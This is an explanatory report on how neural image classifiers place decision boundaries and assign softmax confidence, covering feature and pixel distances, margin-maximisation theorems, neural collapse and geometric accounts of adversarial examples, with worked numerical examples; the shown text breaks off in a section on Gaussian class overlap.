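# Decision boundaries, confidence and opaque features in image classifiers

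## How an image classifier turns pixels into a class and a confidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or ship, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for its answer. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) are learned from labelled examples. A trained network divides the set of all possible images into regions, one per class. The surface between the regions is the decision boundary, and a new picture's class depends on which side of it the picture falls. The confidence is related to the image's distance from the boundary, but less directly than the geometry suggests. Nobody wrote down which patterns in an image determine the boundary's position, so they are harder to identify.

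In the University of Washington lecture *Image Classification*, Krishna (2026) contrasts classifying images with sorting a list of numbers. A programmer can spell out a sorting procedure, but there is no obvious procedure for recognising a cat. When the camera moves, every pixel changes even though the image still shows the same cat.

### From pixels to a confidence

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each described by three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each consists of 3,072 numbers. Listed in order, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 3,072 axes. Every possible picture of that size is a point in this pixel space, and most of the points look like static. The distance between two points is a poor guide to what the pictures show. Krishna compares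 a photograph with three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, and all three are equally far from the original.

The simplest classifier works directly on the pixel values. For each class, it multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. In Krishna's toy example, an image has four pixels with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the cat bias is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. The dog and ship classes have their own weights, which give scores of 437.9 and about 61, so the classifier outputs dog.

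A deep network puts more layers in front of this step. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to each sum, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this function, stacking layers would gain nothing, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) shows. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores, form a vector **h**, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) examines a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network that reduces an image's 3,072 pixel values to 64 activations.

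The final layer is linear again. Each class j has its own weight vector **w**ⱼ and bias bⱼ, and its raw score, the logit, is

zⱼ = **w**ⱼ · **h** + bⱼ

The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Logits can be any size and either sign, so a last formula, softmax, turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Softmax exponentiates every logit, which makes it positive, and divides each result by their total. Confidence is the largest of these values, which belongs to the predicted class, although *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) uses the word for the softmax value of any class. Softmax keeps the logits in order, so it doesn't affect which class is predicted. A calibrated classifier is right on 73% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.73, but softmax doesn't guarantee calibration.

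### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights and a collection of images with known labels, 50,000 of them in the case of CIFAR-10. The standard measure of error is cross-entropy, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the softmax value of the true class. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, gives an example of two images whose true classes receive 0.1 and 0.5. Their losses are 2.30 and 0.69, an average of 1.50. A true class at exactly 1 would give a loss of zero, and since the softmax values sum to one, raising one of them lowers the rest. The derivatives of the loss show which way to adjust each weight to reduce it. For each logit, the derivative is the softmax value minus the target, where the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The derivative for the true class therefore has a size of 0.27 when its softmax value is 0.73,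 and 0.01 when its softmax value is 0.99. It shrinks but never quite reaches zero. The computer works through the data in small random batches, adjusts the weights after each one, and makes many passes over the whole set.

Training with this loss raises and lowers the logits at the training images, and the boundary ends up wherever the two highest logits are equal. No term in the loss sets the boundary's position directly.

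### Regions, and why the boundary is flat in one space and not in the other

A decision region is the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two highest class scores are equal. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) uses a slightly looser definition, in which the boundary between two classes is all points where those two classes score the same. Yousefzadeh adds the condition that no third class scores higher. This excludes an image on which cat and dog tie at 1 while ship scores 5, because that image is well inside the ship region. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) stresses that a tiny change can move an image across the boundary even when the region it leaves is large and in one piece.

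In feature space the boundary is flat, and the proof takes one line. Set the logits of classes i and j equal and rearrange:

(**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ) · **h** + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0

This equation describes a plane, or a hyperplane when **h** has more than three entries. Each region in feature space therefore has flat sides, whatever network produced the activations.

In pixel space the same equation holds, but **h** is now a complicated function of the pixels, so the boundary is generally not flat. A small example is a classifier for images of two pixels, each off (0) or on (1), that must decide whether exactly one pixel is on. No straight line in the pixel plane separates (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1). A hidden layer with two ReLU units makes the classes separable. The first unit outputs h₁ = s, the sum of the pixels, and the second outputs h₂ = s − 1, or zero if that is negative. In feature space,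 both images with one pixel on land at (1,0), the dark image at (0,0) and the fully lit one at (2,1). If the class "one on" has the logit h₁ − 2h₂ and the other class has a constant logit of 0.5, the boundary between them is a straight line in feature space. In the pixel plane, that line corresponds to two parallel lines, s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, and the "one on" region is the band between them.

Larger ReLU networks do the same thing. They divide pixel space into a great many pieces and are linear within each one, so the boundary consists of flat facets. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) derives a formula for the angle at which neighbouring facets meet. The distortion is also easy to see in a trained network. Yousefzadeh plotted the CIFAR-10 network's activations along a straight line in pixel space between two images that it classifies as cat, and the path through feature space was strongly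 curved.

### Pixel distance, feature distance and logit margin

People speak loosely of an image being "close to the boundary", and the phrase can mean any of three quantities.

**Pixel distance** is the size of the smallest change to an image's pixels that changes the predicted class. Size can be measured as the straight-line length of the change or as the largest change to any single pixel value. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) use the largest single change and note that computing the distance exactly is intractable for deep networks. Researchers instead report the size of the smallest class-changing alteration found by a search, which can be larger than the true distance but never smaller.

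**Feature distance** is the distance from the activation vector **h** to the nearest boundary in feature space. Because the boundaries there are flat, it has a formula. For an image in class i, the distance to the boundary with class j is

dⱼ = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ‖

which is the difference of the logits divided by the length of the difference of the two weight vectors. The reason is that the shortest way to the boundary runs straight against the direction **w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ, and every unit of travel that way reduces the logit difference by ‖**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ‖. The feature distance is the smallest dⱼ over all the other classes.

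**Logit margin** is the highest logit minus the second highest, which is the numerator of that formula for the runner-up class. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that when all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, margin and feature distance are proportional and rank images identically. Otherwise, they can disagree even about which class is nearest. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 1 below the winner's and their weight vectors are 1 apart, while the third class's logit is 1.5 below the winner's and their weight vectors are 3 apart. The runner-up's boundary is then 1 away, while the third class's boundary is only 0.5 away.

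In a two-class example, let the activations be (2, 1), the class weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the biases zero. The logits are 2 and 1, so the first class wins with a logit margin of 1. The weight vectors differ by (1, −1), which has length √2 ≈ 1.41. Dividing the margin by this length gives a feature distance of 1/1.41 ≈ 0.71. The nearest boundary point is (1.5, 1.5), where both logits are 1.5. The confidence is e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73. The pixel distance can't be calculated from this example because it depends on all the layers that produced the activations.

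Doubling both weight vectors raises the logits to 4 and 2, the margin to 2 and the confidence to 0.88, but the boundary does not move and the feature distance is still 0.71. Confidence depends on the logits, which depend on the scale of the weights as well as on geometry. With two classes, the margin m fully determines the confidence, which is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). With more classes, the confidence also depends on the logits of the classes below the runner-up. In a ten-class problem, a margin of 1 can give any confidence from about 0.23, when the nine losing classes all tie, up to just under 0.73, when eight of them score very low.

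Yousefzadeh ran the first CIFAR-10 test picture, a cat, through the 20-layer network and computed the distance from its 64 activations to the boundary with each of the other nine classes. Bird was nearest at 2.546, followed by dog at 2.629, and truck was furthest at 3.849. These figures differ slightly from what the formula would give because Yousefzadeh allowed only boundary points with non-negative activations, the only kind a ReLU layer can produce. This restriction can lengthen a distance but not shorten it. Every point within 2.546 of the cat's activations belongs to the cat region, and the activations of 506 other CIFAR-10 images fall within that distance.

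Yousefzadeh then searched for an image whose activations land exactly on the nearest boundary point in feature space, and the result looked very different from the original photograph. But images so close to the original in pixel space that a person would struggle to tell them apart can also lie across a boundary. The nearest boundary point in feature space generally doesn't correspond to the nearest one in pixel space, so a large distance to the boundary in feature space doesn't prove that the distance in pixel space is also large.

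### Perturbations, cues and features

An adversarial perturbation is a small alteration to an image, found by optimisation, that changes the predicted class but not what a person sees. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the smallest change that reaches the boundary, so its length is the pixel distance to the boundary. One of Yousefzadeh's test images lay 2.494 from the nearest boundary in feature space, while an adversarial copy of it, which the network classified as an airplane, lay 0.0001 from one. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers perturb the training images in this way and train the network to give them their original labels. This helps, but Ngnawé and colleagues observe that even the most robust models remain sensitive to some imperceptible changes.

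The remaining terms describe what the boundary depends on. A cue is a pattern in the image, such as an outline, a texture or a colour, that helps to tell classes apart. A feature is something the network represents internally, usually taken to be a direction in its activations. A unit is one component of a layer's output, either a single neuron or a single convolutional channel. For example, the pointed outline of a cat's ears is a cue. If the activations shift in a consistent direction whenever such ears are present, that direction is a candidate feature, which may or may not line up with any one unit.

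Many papers use "feature" to mean what this report calls a cue, and some use it for both. Yousefzadeh, for example, applies it to visual patterns like the shape of a cat's ears and also to the 64 activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain the confusion using philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that carries information, and its content, which is the thing in the world that the information is about. In these terms, a feature is a vehicle, and a cue is the sort of content it might have.

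Even in its internal sense, "feature" has no settled definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called features, from individual neurons to parts of circuits. Early work on image classifiers favoured neurons, such as one for red and another for vertical edges. Many researchers now favour directions that run across several neurons, partly because a layer may hold more features than it has dimensions (superposition). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires activity in the structure to predict a concept's presence and be causally relevant to it, which is a stricter test than matching the concept. A direction that passes this test may still be only one of several places where the network represents the same thing.

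## Proofs about where training places the boundary

If a classifier can separate its training images without error, it can usually do so with infinitely many boundaries, some of which pass very close to the images. For linear classifiers, theorists have proved which one training converges to. Their results for deep networks are weaker and mostly concern the size of the weights rather than distances between images.

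### Linear classifiers

The simplest case has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and one weight vector **w** with no bias. The classifier outputs the sign of **w** · **x**, where **x** is the list of pixel values. The training data are separable, meaning that some **w** classifies every example correctly. Let u be an example's label times **w** · **x**, which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), is the two-class version of cross-entropy and is close to e⁻ᵘ when u is large.

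The maximum-margin separator is the boundary whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. The shortest weight vector **w** that satisfies u ≥ 1 for every example defines this boundary. The nearest example then lies 1/‖**w**‖ from the boundary, so the shortest vector gives the largest distance.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent approaches this separator from any starting weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, as ordinary training does, but each step uses all the examples instead of a random batch. The result is surprising because the loss has no term for distance.

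The first step is to show that the weights grow without limit. Each training example pulls the weights in a direction that raises its own score, u. If a vector separates the data, all these pulls have a positive component along it, so they can't cancel out, and the gradient isn't zero at any finite weights. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss always drives the gradient towards zero. Both can hold only if every example's u grows without limit, and the weights with it.

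As the weights grow, eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, have any noticeable effect on training. The strength of an example's effect is about e⁻ᵘ. Suppose the direction of the weights is nearly fixed and one example is twice as far from the boundary as another. When the nearer one has u = 10, the farther one has u = 20, and its effect is about 22,000 times weaker.

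The weights are the sum of all past updates, and the early updates become negligible. The final direction is therefore a sum of support vectors, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative number. This is exactly what the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions require of a solution to the maximum-margin problem. The optimum of a constrained problem must normally satisfy these conditions, and in this problem only the optimum does.

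That sketch assumes that the direction converges. The full proof establishes this and gives the rate. After t steps the weights are **ŵ** log t plus a much smaller remainder, where **ŵ** is the maximum-margin vector. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Since log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, halving the error that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. The boundary can therefore keep moving long after the classifier gets every training example right.

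The theorem assumes separable data, a loss with an exponential tail and a small fixed step size. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular training method that adapts its step sizes, changes the limit. Treating a bias term as one more weight also changes it slightly, because training then keeps the bias small as well, and the resulting boundary does not have quite the widest margin.

### Deep networks

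The theorem extends to several classes, and it applies to the last layer of a deep network if the activations stay fixed. The flat boundary in feature space then approaches the maximum-margin one. Ordinary training also changes the activations, so a theory of deep networks has to cover all the weights at once.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, did this for networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases have this property, and the power is the number of layers. Doubling every weight in such a three-layer network multiplies its logits by eight without moving the boundary. To compare margins fairly, Lyu and Li divide the smallest logit margin on any training image by the length of the whole weight vector raised to that same power, and call the result the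 normalised margin.

The proof assumes that at some point the training loss falls below a threshold low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the true normalised margin shrinks to zero. The direction of the weights approaches that of a KKT point of the problem of finding the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a logit margin of at least 1.

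The result for deep networks is weaker than the linear one in three ways. In a deep network, many weight settings can satisfy the KKT conditions without maximising the normalised margin, so training may stop short of the largest margin. The proof for ReLU networks covers only gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the version with ordinary steps requires smoother activation functions. Bias terms in the deeper layers break the scaling property that the proof requires. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks with and without biases on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the normalised margin kept rising in both. With a constant step size, it rose slowly, to about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. It reached about 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss fell.

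### Neural collapse

The theorems leave open what the activations themselves look like at the end of training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this and found a very regular arrangement. They studied the period after a network first classifies essentially all its training images correctly, while training continues to push the loss towards zero. Four things happen together:

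- The activations of each class's training images gather around their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The weight vectors of the final layer line up with these centred means.
- The network's answer approaches a simple rule, which is to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

The angle between the centred class means follows from their symmetry. Suppose K classes have equally many images and their centred means are scaled to length 1. The centred means sum to zero because they are measured from their own average. If every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of the sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives c = −1/(K − 1).

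For K = 3 the cosine is −1/2, so the means point 120° apart. They can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and each decision region is a 120° wedge around one of them. If the weight vectors equal the means and the biases are zero, an activation at the first mean has logits 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so its logit margin is 1.5. Any two weight vectors are 1.73 apart, so the feature distance is 1.5/1.73 ≈ 0.87, half the distance between two means. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96°. For any K, this arrangement is called a simplex. All pairs of its weight vectors are equally far apart, so ranking images by logit margin or by feature distance gives the same order.

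Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets that included MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They balanced the classes and did not add altered copies of the training images (data augmentation). For each of the 21 pairings of design and dataset, they reported the network with the best test error. In all 21, the measurements moved towards the collapsed arrangement. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the signs of collapse appear before training error reaches zero and strengthen gradually afterwards.

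The proofs in the 2020 paper cover only half of this. If the activations have already collapsed to a simplex, a maximum-margin final layer must have weights aligned with the class means and must choose the nearest mean. The proofs use the multi-class version of the theorem by Soudry and colleagues, but they don't explain why the activations form a simplex. Later theories often study "unconstrained features", treating the activations as free variables instead of as outputs of the earlier layers. That makes the mathematics tractable but removes the images from the problem. An August 2026 survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, lists the number of parameters, the loss and the training dynamics among the factors that researchers have linked to collapse.

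The arrangement also describes training images much better than new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images, and that in several settings stronger collapse on training data coincided with worse test performance. Papyan and colleagues' own results are mixed. Between zero training error and the end of training, test accuracy rose in most pairings of network and dataset, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.0% to 62.4%.

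### Why a wide margin allows a tiny pixel distance

A collapsed network spaces its classes as evenly as feature space permits, but an image can still be very close to the boundary in pixel space because the layers can stretch distances. If a small change to the pixels moves the activations a hundred times as far, an image 0.87 from the boundary in feature space can be only 0.0087 from it in pixel space. Collapse requires some stretching because two training images from different classes may look much alike, yet their activations must end up as far apart as those of any other two classes.

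A large normalised margin doesn't guarantee that the decision boundary is far from the training images in pixel distance. For fully connected ReLU networks, Lyu and Li note that the normalised margin gives a lower bound on every training image's pixel distance to the boundary, but this bound can be too low to be useful. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the network with the larger normalised margin has the smaller pixel distance.

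This example has 100 training images of 100 pixels each. Image i has the value 10 in pixel i and 0 everywhere else. The first 50 images belong to the positive class and the other 50 to the negative class. Both networks have one hidden ReLU unit per image, and their output is the sum of the first 50 units minus the sum of the other 50.

In the robust network, unit j computes xⱼ/5 − 1, or zero if that is negative. For image j, unit j outputs 1, and the other units have inputs of −1, well below the zero at which they switch on. An attacker has to move the image a pixel distance of at least 5 to reach the boundary, for example by lowering its bright pixel from 10 to 5.

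In the fragile network, unit j computes xⱼ/10, or zero if that is negative. This network gives the same outputs as the robust one on all the training images, but on each image every unit except one has an input of exactly zero, the point where it switches on. Adding 0.2 to each of the 50 pixels that belong to negative images therefore raises each of their units by 0.02. On a positive image, these increases together subtract 1 from the output and bring it to zero. The length of this change is 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41. With 10,000 pixels and images, the distance to the boundary is 50 for the robust network and still at most 1.41 for the fragile one.

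The fragile network nevertheless has the larger normalised margin, because its weights and biases are smaller overall. Their squares add up to 204 in the robust network and 101 in the fragile one, so the normalised margins are 1/204 and 1/101. The robust network needs its biases to keep the irrelevant units switched off, and the maximum-margin problem penalises those biases.

### Theorems on convergence to fragile networks

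Vardi and colleagues turned this example into a theorem about trained networks. Their images are vectors of length √d, where d is the number of pixel values, and no two of them are strongly correlated. They first show that a robust two-layer ReLU network exists for such data. It has at least one unit per training image, and changing its answer on any of those images takes a perturbation whose length is proportional to √d, which is about the largest possible for images of that length.

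They then show that every KKT point of the maximum-margin problem is fragile. If there are m training images and each class makes up a fixed share of them, a change of length proportional to √(d/m) flips the network's answer on every training image. When m grows in proportion to d, this length stays constant, while the length needed to flip the robust network's answer grows with √d.

The proof builds the harmful change by adding up all the positive training images, subtracting all the negative ones and shrinking the result. At a KKT point, the weights of every hidden unit are a combination of training images. Because the images are nearly uncorrelated, subtracting this one vector from a positive image lowers the inputs to all units that raise the output and raises the inputs to all units that lower it. Each unit changes only a little, but all the changes lower the output, which falls from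 exactly 1 to −1 or below. For a negative image, adding the vector has the opposite effect.

This vector depends only on the training data, so it works against any two-layer network that gradient flow might reach, whatever its width or starting weights. That matches observations that a single perturbation can often fool a real classifier on many images, and that perturbations made for one real network often fool another.

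The assumptions are far from ordinary practice, though. The theorem covers only two-layer networks that separate two classes and are trained by gradient flow to zero loss, and it proves fragility only on the training images. It also limits the size of the dataset. For images with 3,072 pixel values, like those in CIFAR-10, it allows at most 1,024 images, even if they are perfectly uncorrelated. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and they are strongly correlated. An extension permits datasets of any size as long as the images exactly on the margin meet the conditions. In experiments on random points with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, the researchers used up to d^1.5 examples in d dimensions, many more than the theorem allows. A single small perturbation still flipped the classification of every example on or near the margin, and these made up at least 92% of the total. Varying the network's width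 from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

Later work relaxed the assumption of uncorrelated images. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies data that form clusters, as images of one class might. Gradient flow again leads two-layer ReLU networks to fragile solutions, although robust ones exist. The fragile networks classify new examples well, so good test accuracy is not evidence of robustness. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, then proved that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if a polynomial version of ReLU replaces the standard one. The fragility therefore depends on the architecture and the data as well as on gradient training.

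Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed how quickly training reaches the safest boundary in about the smallest non-linear case possible, with two ReLU units and two training points at −1 and 1 on a line. The safest boundary is at 0, midway between the points, and gradient descent with ordinary steps converges to it. Once the loss is low, the boundary's position after t steps is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights, while its denominator grows only like log t. For almost all starting weights, the boundary therefore approaches 0 no faster than 1/log t, as slowly as in the linear case. The researchers argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

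### The dimpled manifold account

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a geometric hypothesis about the boundary in deep networks, which they support with experiments but do not prove. They start from the observation that natural photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space, on or near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions. The training loss depends on the boundary only at images on this surface, and the network can use all the other dimensions.

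In their account, training has two phases. The boundary first moves very close to the image surface and runs nearly parallel to it. It then develops shallow dimples, which put each training image on the correct side. The researchers trained a small network on clusters of red and blue points, arranged in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet inside a cube. The boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming upright walls between them as one might expect.

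If this also happens with photographs, the shortest path across the boundary leads off the surface. That would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise rather than the other class. On this view, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

To test the idea on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They then searched for perturbations with and without requiring each step to stay along the surface. Perturbations along the surface had to be 3.6 to 6.2 times as long as unrestricted ones, while those that avoided the surface were only 1% to 3% longer. Some perturbations along the surface changed the image in ways that made sense to the eye, such as recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to make it more like a bird.

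These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a surface with few dimensions. If the surface has k of the n dimensions, a random vector is about √(n/k) times as long as its projection onto the surface. If a classifier were roughly linear near the image and equally sensitive to directions along the surface and perpendicular to it, the perturbations that change its output would also have to be about √(n/k) times as long when restricted to the surface as when unrestricted.

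| Dataset | Dimensions of surface / pixel space | Expected ratio for random directions | Perturbation length / length of its shadow on the surface | On-surface length / unrestricted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Compared with random vectors, the perturbations were more perpendicular to the surface on CIFAR-10 but less perpendicular on MNIST and ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can already handle it, but that doesn't explain the ImageNet result.

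Another objection is that adversarial images also exist on the surface. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that perturbed images confined to an approximate surface fooled classifiers more often than those off it. This doesn't strictly contradict the longer distances that Shamir and colleagues found, since it concerns success rates rather than distances, and both studies depend on how well they approximated the surface. But it means that leaving the surface can't be the whole explanation. Shamir and colleagues also list the transfer of perturbations between networks as an open problem.

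In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a different geometry, in which the boundary doesn't have to follow the image surface. Starting from random noise, they searched for images that a CIFAR-10 network assigned to a given class with confidence above 0.9. For each class, these images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space, while natural images of a class varied along only 10 to 20. A set that has nearly as many dimensions as pixel space passes close to every point in it, so any image would be near every class.

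Their calculation uses an idealised ellipsoid in place of the real set. As its dimension rises from low to full, the typical distance from a random point falls from about 22 to about 7, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Even the shorter distance is four times the longest change allowed by the usual limit on adversarial perturbations, 8/255 per pixel value, so the ellipsoid alone doesn't explain how small real perturbations are. The stronger evidence comes from 18 trained networks, in which lower-dimensional sets went with greater distances and better resistance to attack. These are correlations, so they don't show whether reducing the dimension would itself make a network robust.

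## Proofs about how confidence changes with distance

The theorems in the previous section concern the boundary's position, which decides an image's class. Confidence also depends on how quickly the logits separate on either side of the boundary. In feature space, a few lines of algebra give the exact relation between distance and confidence for two classes, and bounds on it for more than two. No such formula exists for pixel space, where the best-known theorem is a negative result about inputs far from the training images.

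### Two classes

With two classes, the confidence is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)), where z₁ is the higher logit. Dividing top and bottom by exp(z₁) gives

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where m = z₁ − z₂ is the logit margin. This is the logistic function. The margin equals the feature distance d multiplied by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, so

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−‖**w**₁ − **w**₂‖ d))

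Confidence is 0.5 on the boundary. As the margin grows, confidence rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1. Margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10 give confidences of 0.73, 0.88, 0.993 and 0.99995. Once the margin is large, each further unit of margin divides the gap between the confidence and 1 by about 2.7. An image with a margin of 20 is twice as far from the boundary as one with a margin of 10, but both have a confidence of 1.00 to two decimal places.

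In the earlier two-class example, doubling the weights raised the confidence from 0.73 to 0.88 without moving the boundary. An image reaches a confidence of 0.9 at a distance of 1.55 from the boundary in the original network and 0.78 in the network with doubled weights.

Higher confidence means greater feature distance within either network, but the same confidence can correspond to very different distances in different networks. Confidence can also keep rising after the boundary has almost stopped moving, because training on separable images makes the weights grow in norm indefinitely.

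*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses a very simple classifier to prove that high confidence doesn't guarantee a large pixel distance to the decision boundary. One logit is always 0. The other equals A at a chosen image and falls by n for every unit of pixel distance in one direction. A and n can be arbitrarily large. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the confidence at the image is 0.99995, but the boundary is only 0.01 away. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training produces them.

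### More than two classes

With K classes, the same division gives

p = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(−(z₁ − zₖ)))

where the sum runs over the K − 1 losing classes. The runner-up contributes e⁻ᵐ. Every other losing class contributes at most that much, if it ties with the runner-up, and almost nothing if its logit is very low. The confidence therefore satisfies

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ) ≤ p ≤ 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

For a margin of 5 and 1,000 classes, the limits are 0.13 and 0.99.

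The margin that guarantees a confidence of 0.9 is log(9(K − 1)), which is 2.2 for two classes, 4.4 for ten and 9.1 for a thousand. A confidence of 0.99 implies a margin of at least 4.6, however many classes there are. Low confidence is harder to interpret, because an image with a confidence of 0.13 may have as large a margin over its runner-up as one with a confidence of 0.99.

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, turned limits of this kind into limits based on feature distance. Let g be the smallest distance between any two of the final layer's weight vectors and G the largest. An image at feature distance d is at least d from its boundary with every other class, so every losing logit is at least gd below the winner. The class whose boundary is nearest has a logit at most Gd below it. Substituting these into the formula for K classes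 gives

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵍᵈ) ≤ p ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−Gd))

Yousefzadeh measured g = 0.876 and G = 0.969 in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Those values give the following limits:

| Feature distance | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
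| 5 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.9996 |

The average distance to the boundaries in this network is 5, close to the distance of 5.02 that guarantees a confidence of 0.9. The limits on confidence are wide near the boundary, so an image at distance 1 could have almost any low confidence.

Yousefzadeh also states a tighter lower limit, which replaces g with the distance between the weight vectors of the predicted class and the class whose boundary is nearest. This version fails when the nearest class is not the runner-up. In the first section's example of such a case, the tighter limit would guarantee a confidence of 0.69, but the actual confidence is 0.63.

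The limits are fairly close together at larger distances because g and G differ by only 11%. Neural collapse would make g and G equal. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports roughly this arrangement in several trained networks, whose final-layer weight vectors had similar lengths and were spaced at nearly even angles. With many classes the spacing was less even, because the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions. Uneven spacing and a larger K both move the limits further apart.

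These limits apply everywhere in feature space, including far from the training images. In Yousefzadeh's network, the activations of the training images span a region 10.4 across, inside a box formed by the range of each activation that measures 110 from corner to corner. Any point in the box at least 5.02 from every decision boundary gets a confidence of 0.9 or more, even if it resembles nothing in the training set. But many points in the box may not be the activations of any possible image, so we can't infer from the box's size how many images get unwarranted confidence.

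### When confidence ought to follow distance

Whether confidence should rise with distance depends on how the classes overlap. In the simplest case, two classes are equally common and the examples of each scatter around its mean in a Gaussian (a bell curve) with the same variance σ² in every direction. The density of a class with mean **μ** at a point **x** is proportional to exp(−‖**x** − **μ**‖² / 2σ²). The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is therefore

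(‖**x** − **μ**₀‖² − ‖**x** − **μ**₁‖²) / 2σ²

The terms in ‖**x**‖² cancel, which leaves a linear function of **x**. It equals αr, where r is the signed distance from the plane midway between the means, positive on the side of class 1, and α = ‖**μ**₁ − **μ**₀‖ / σ². The true probability of class 1 is

P(class 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αr))

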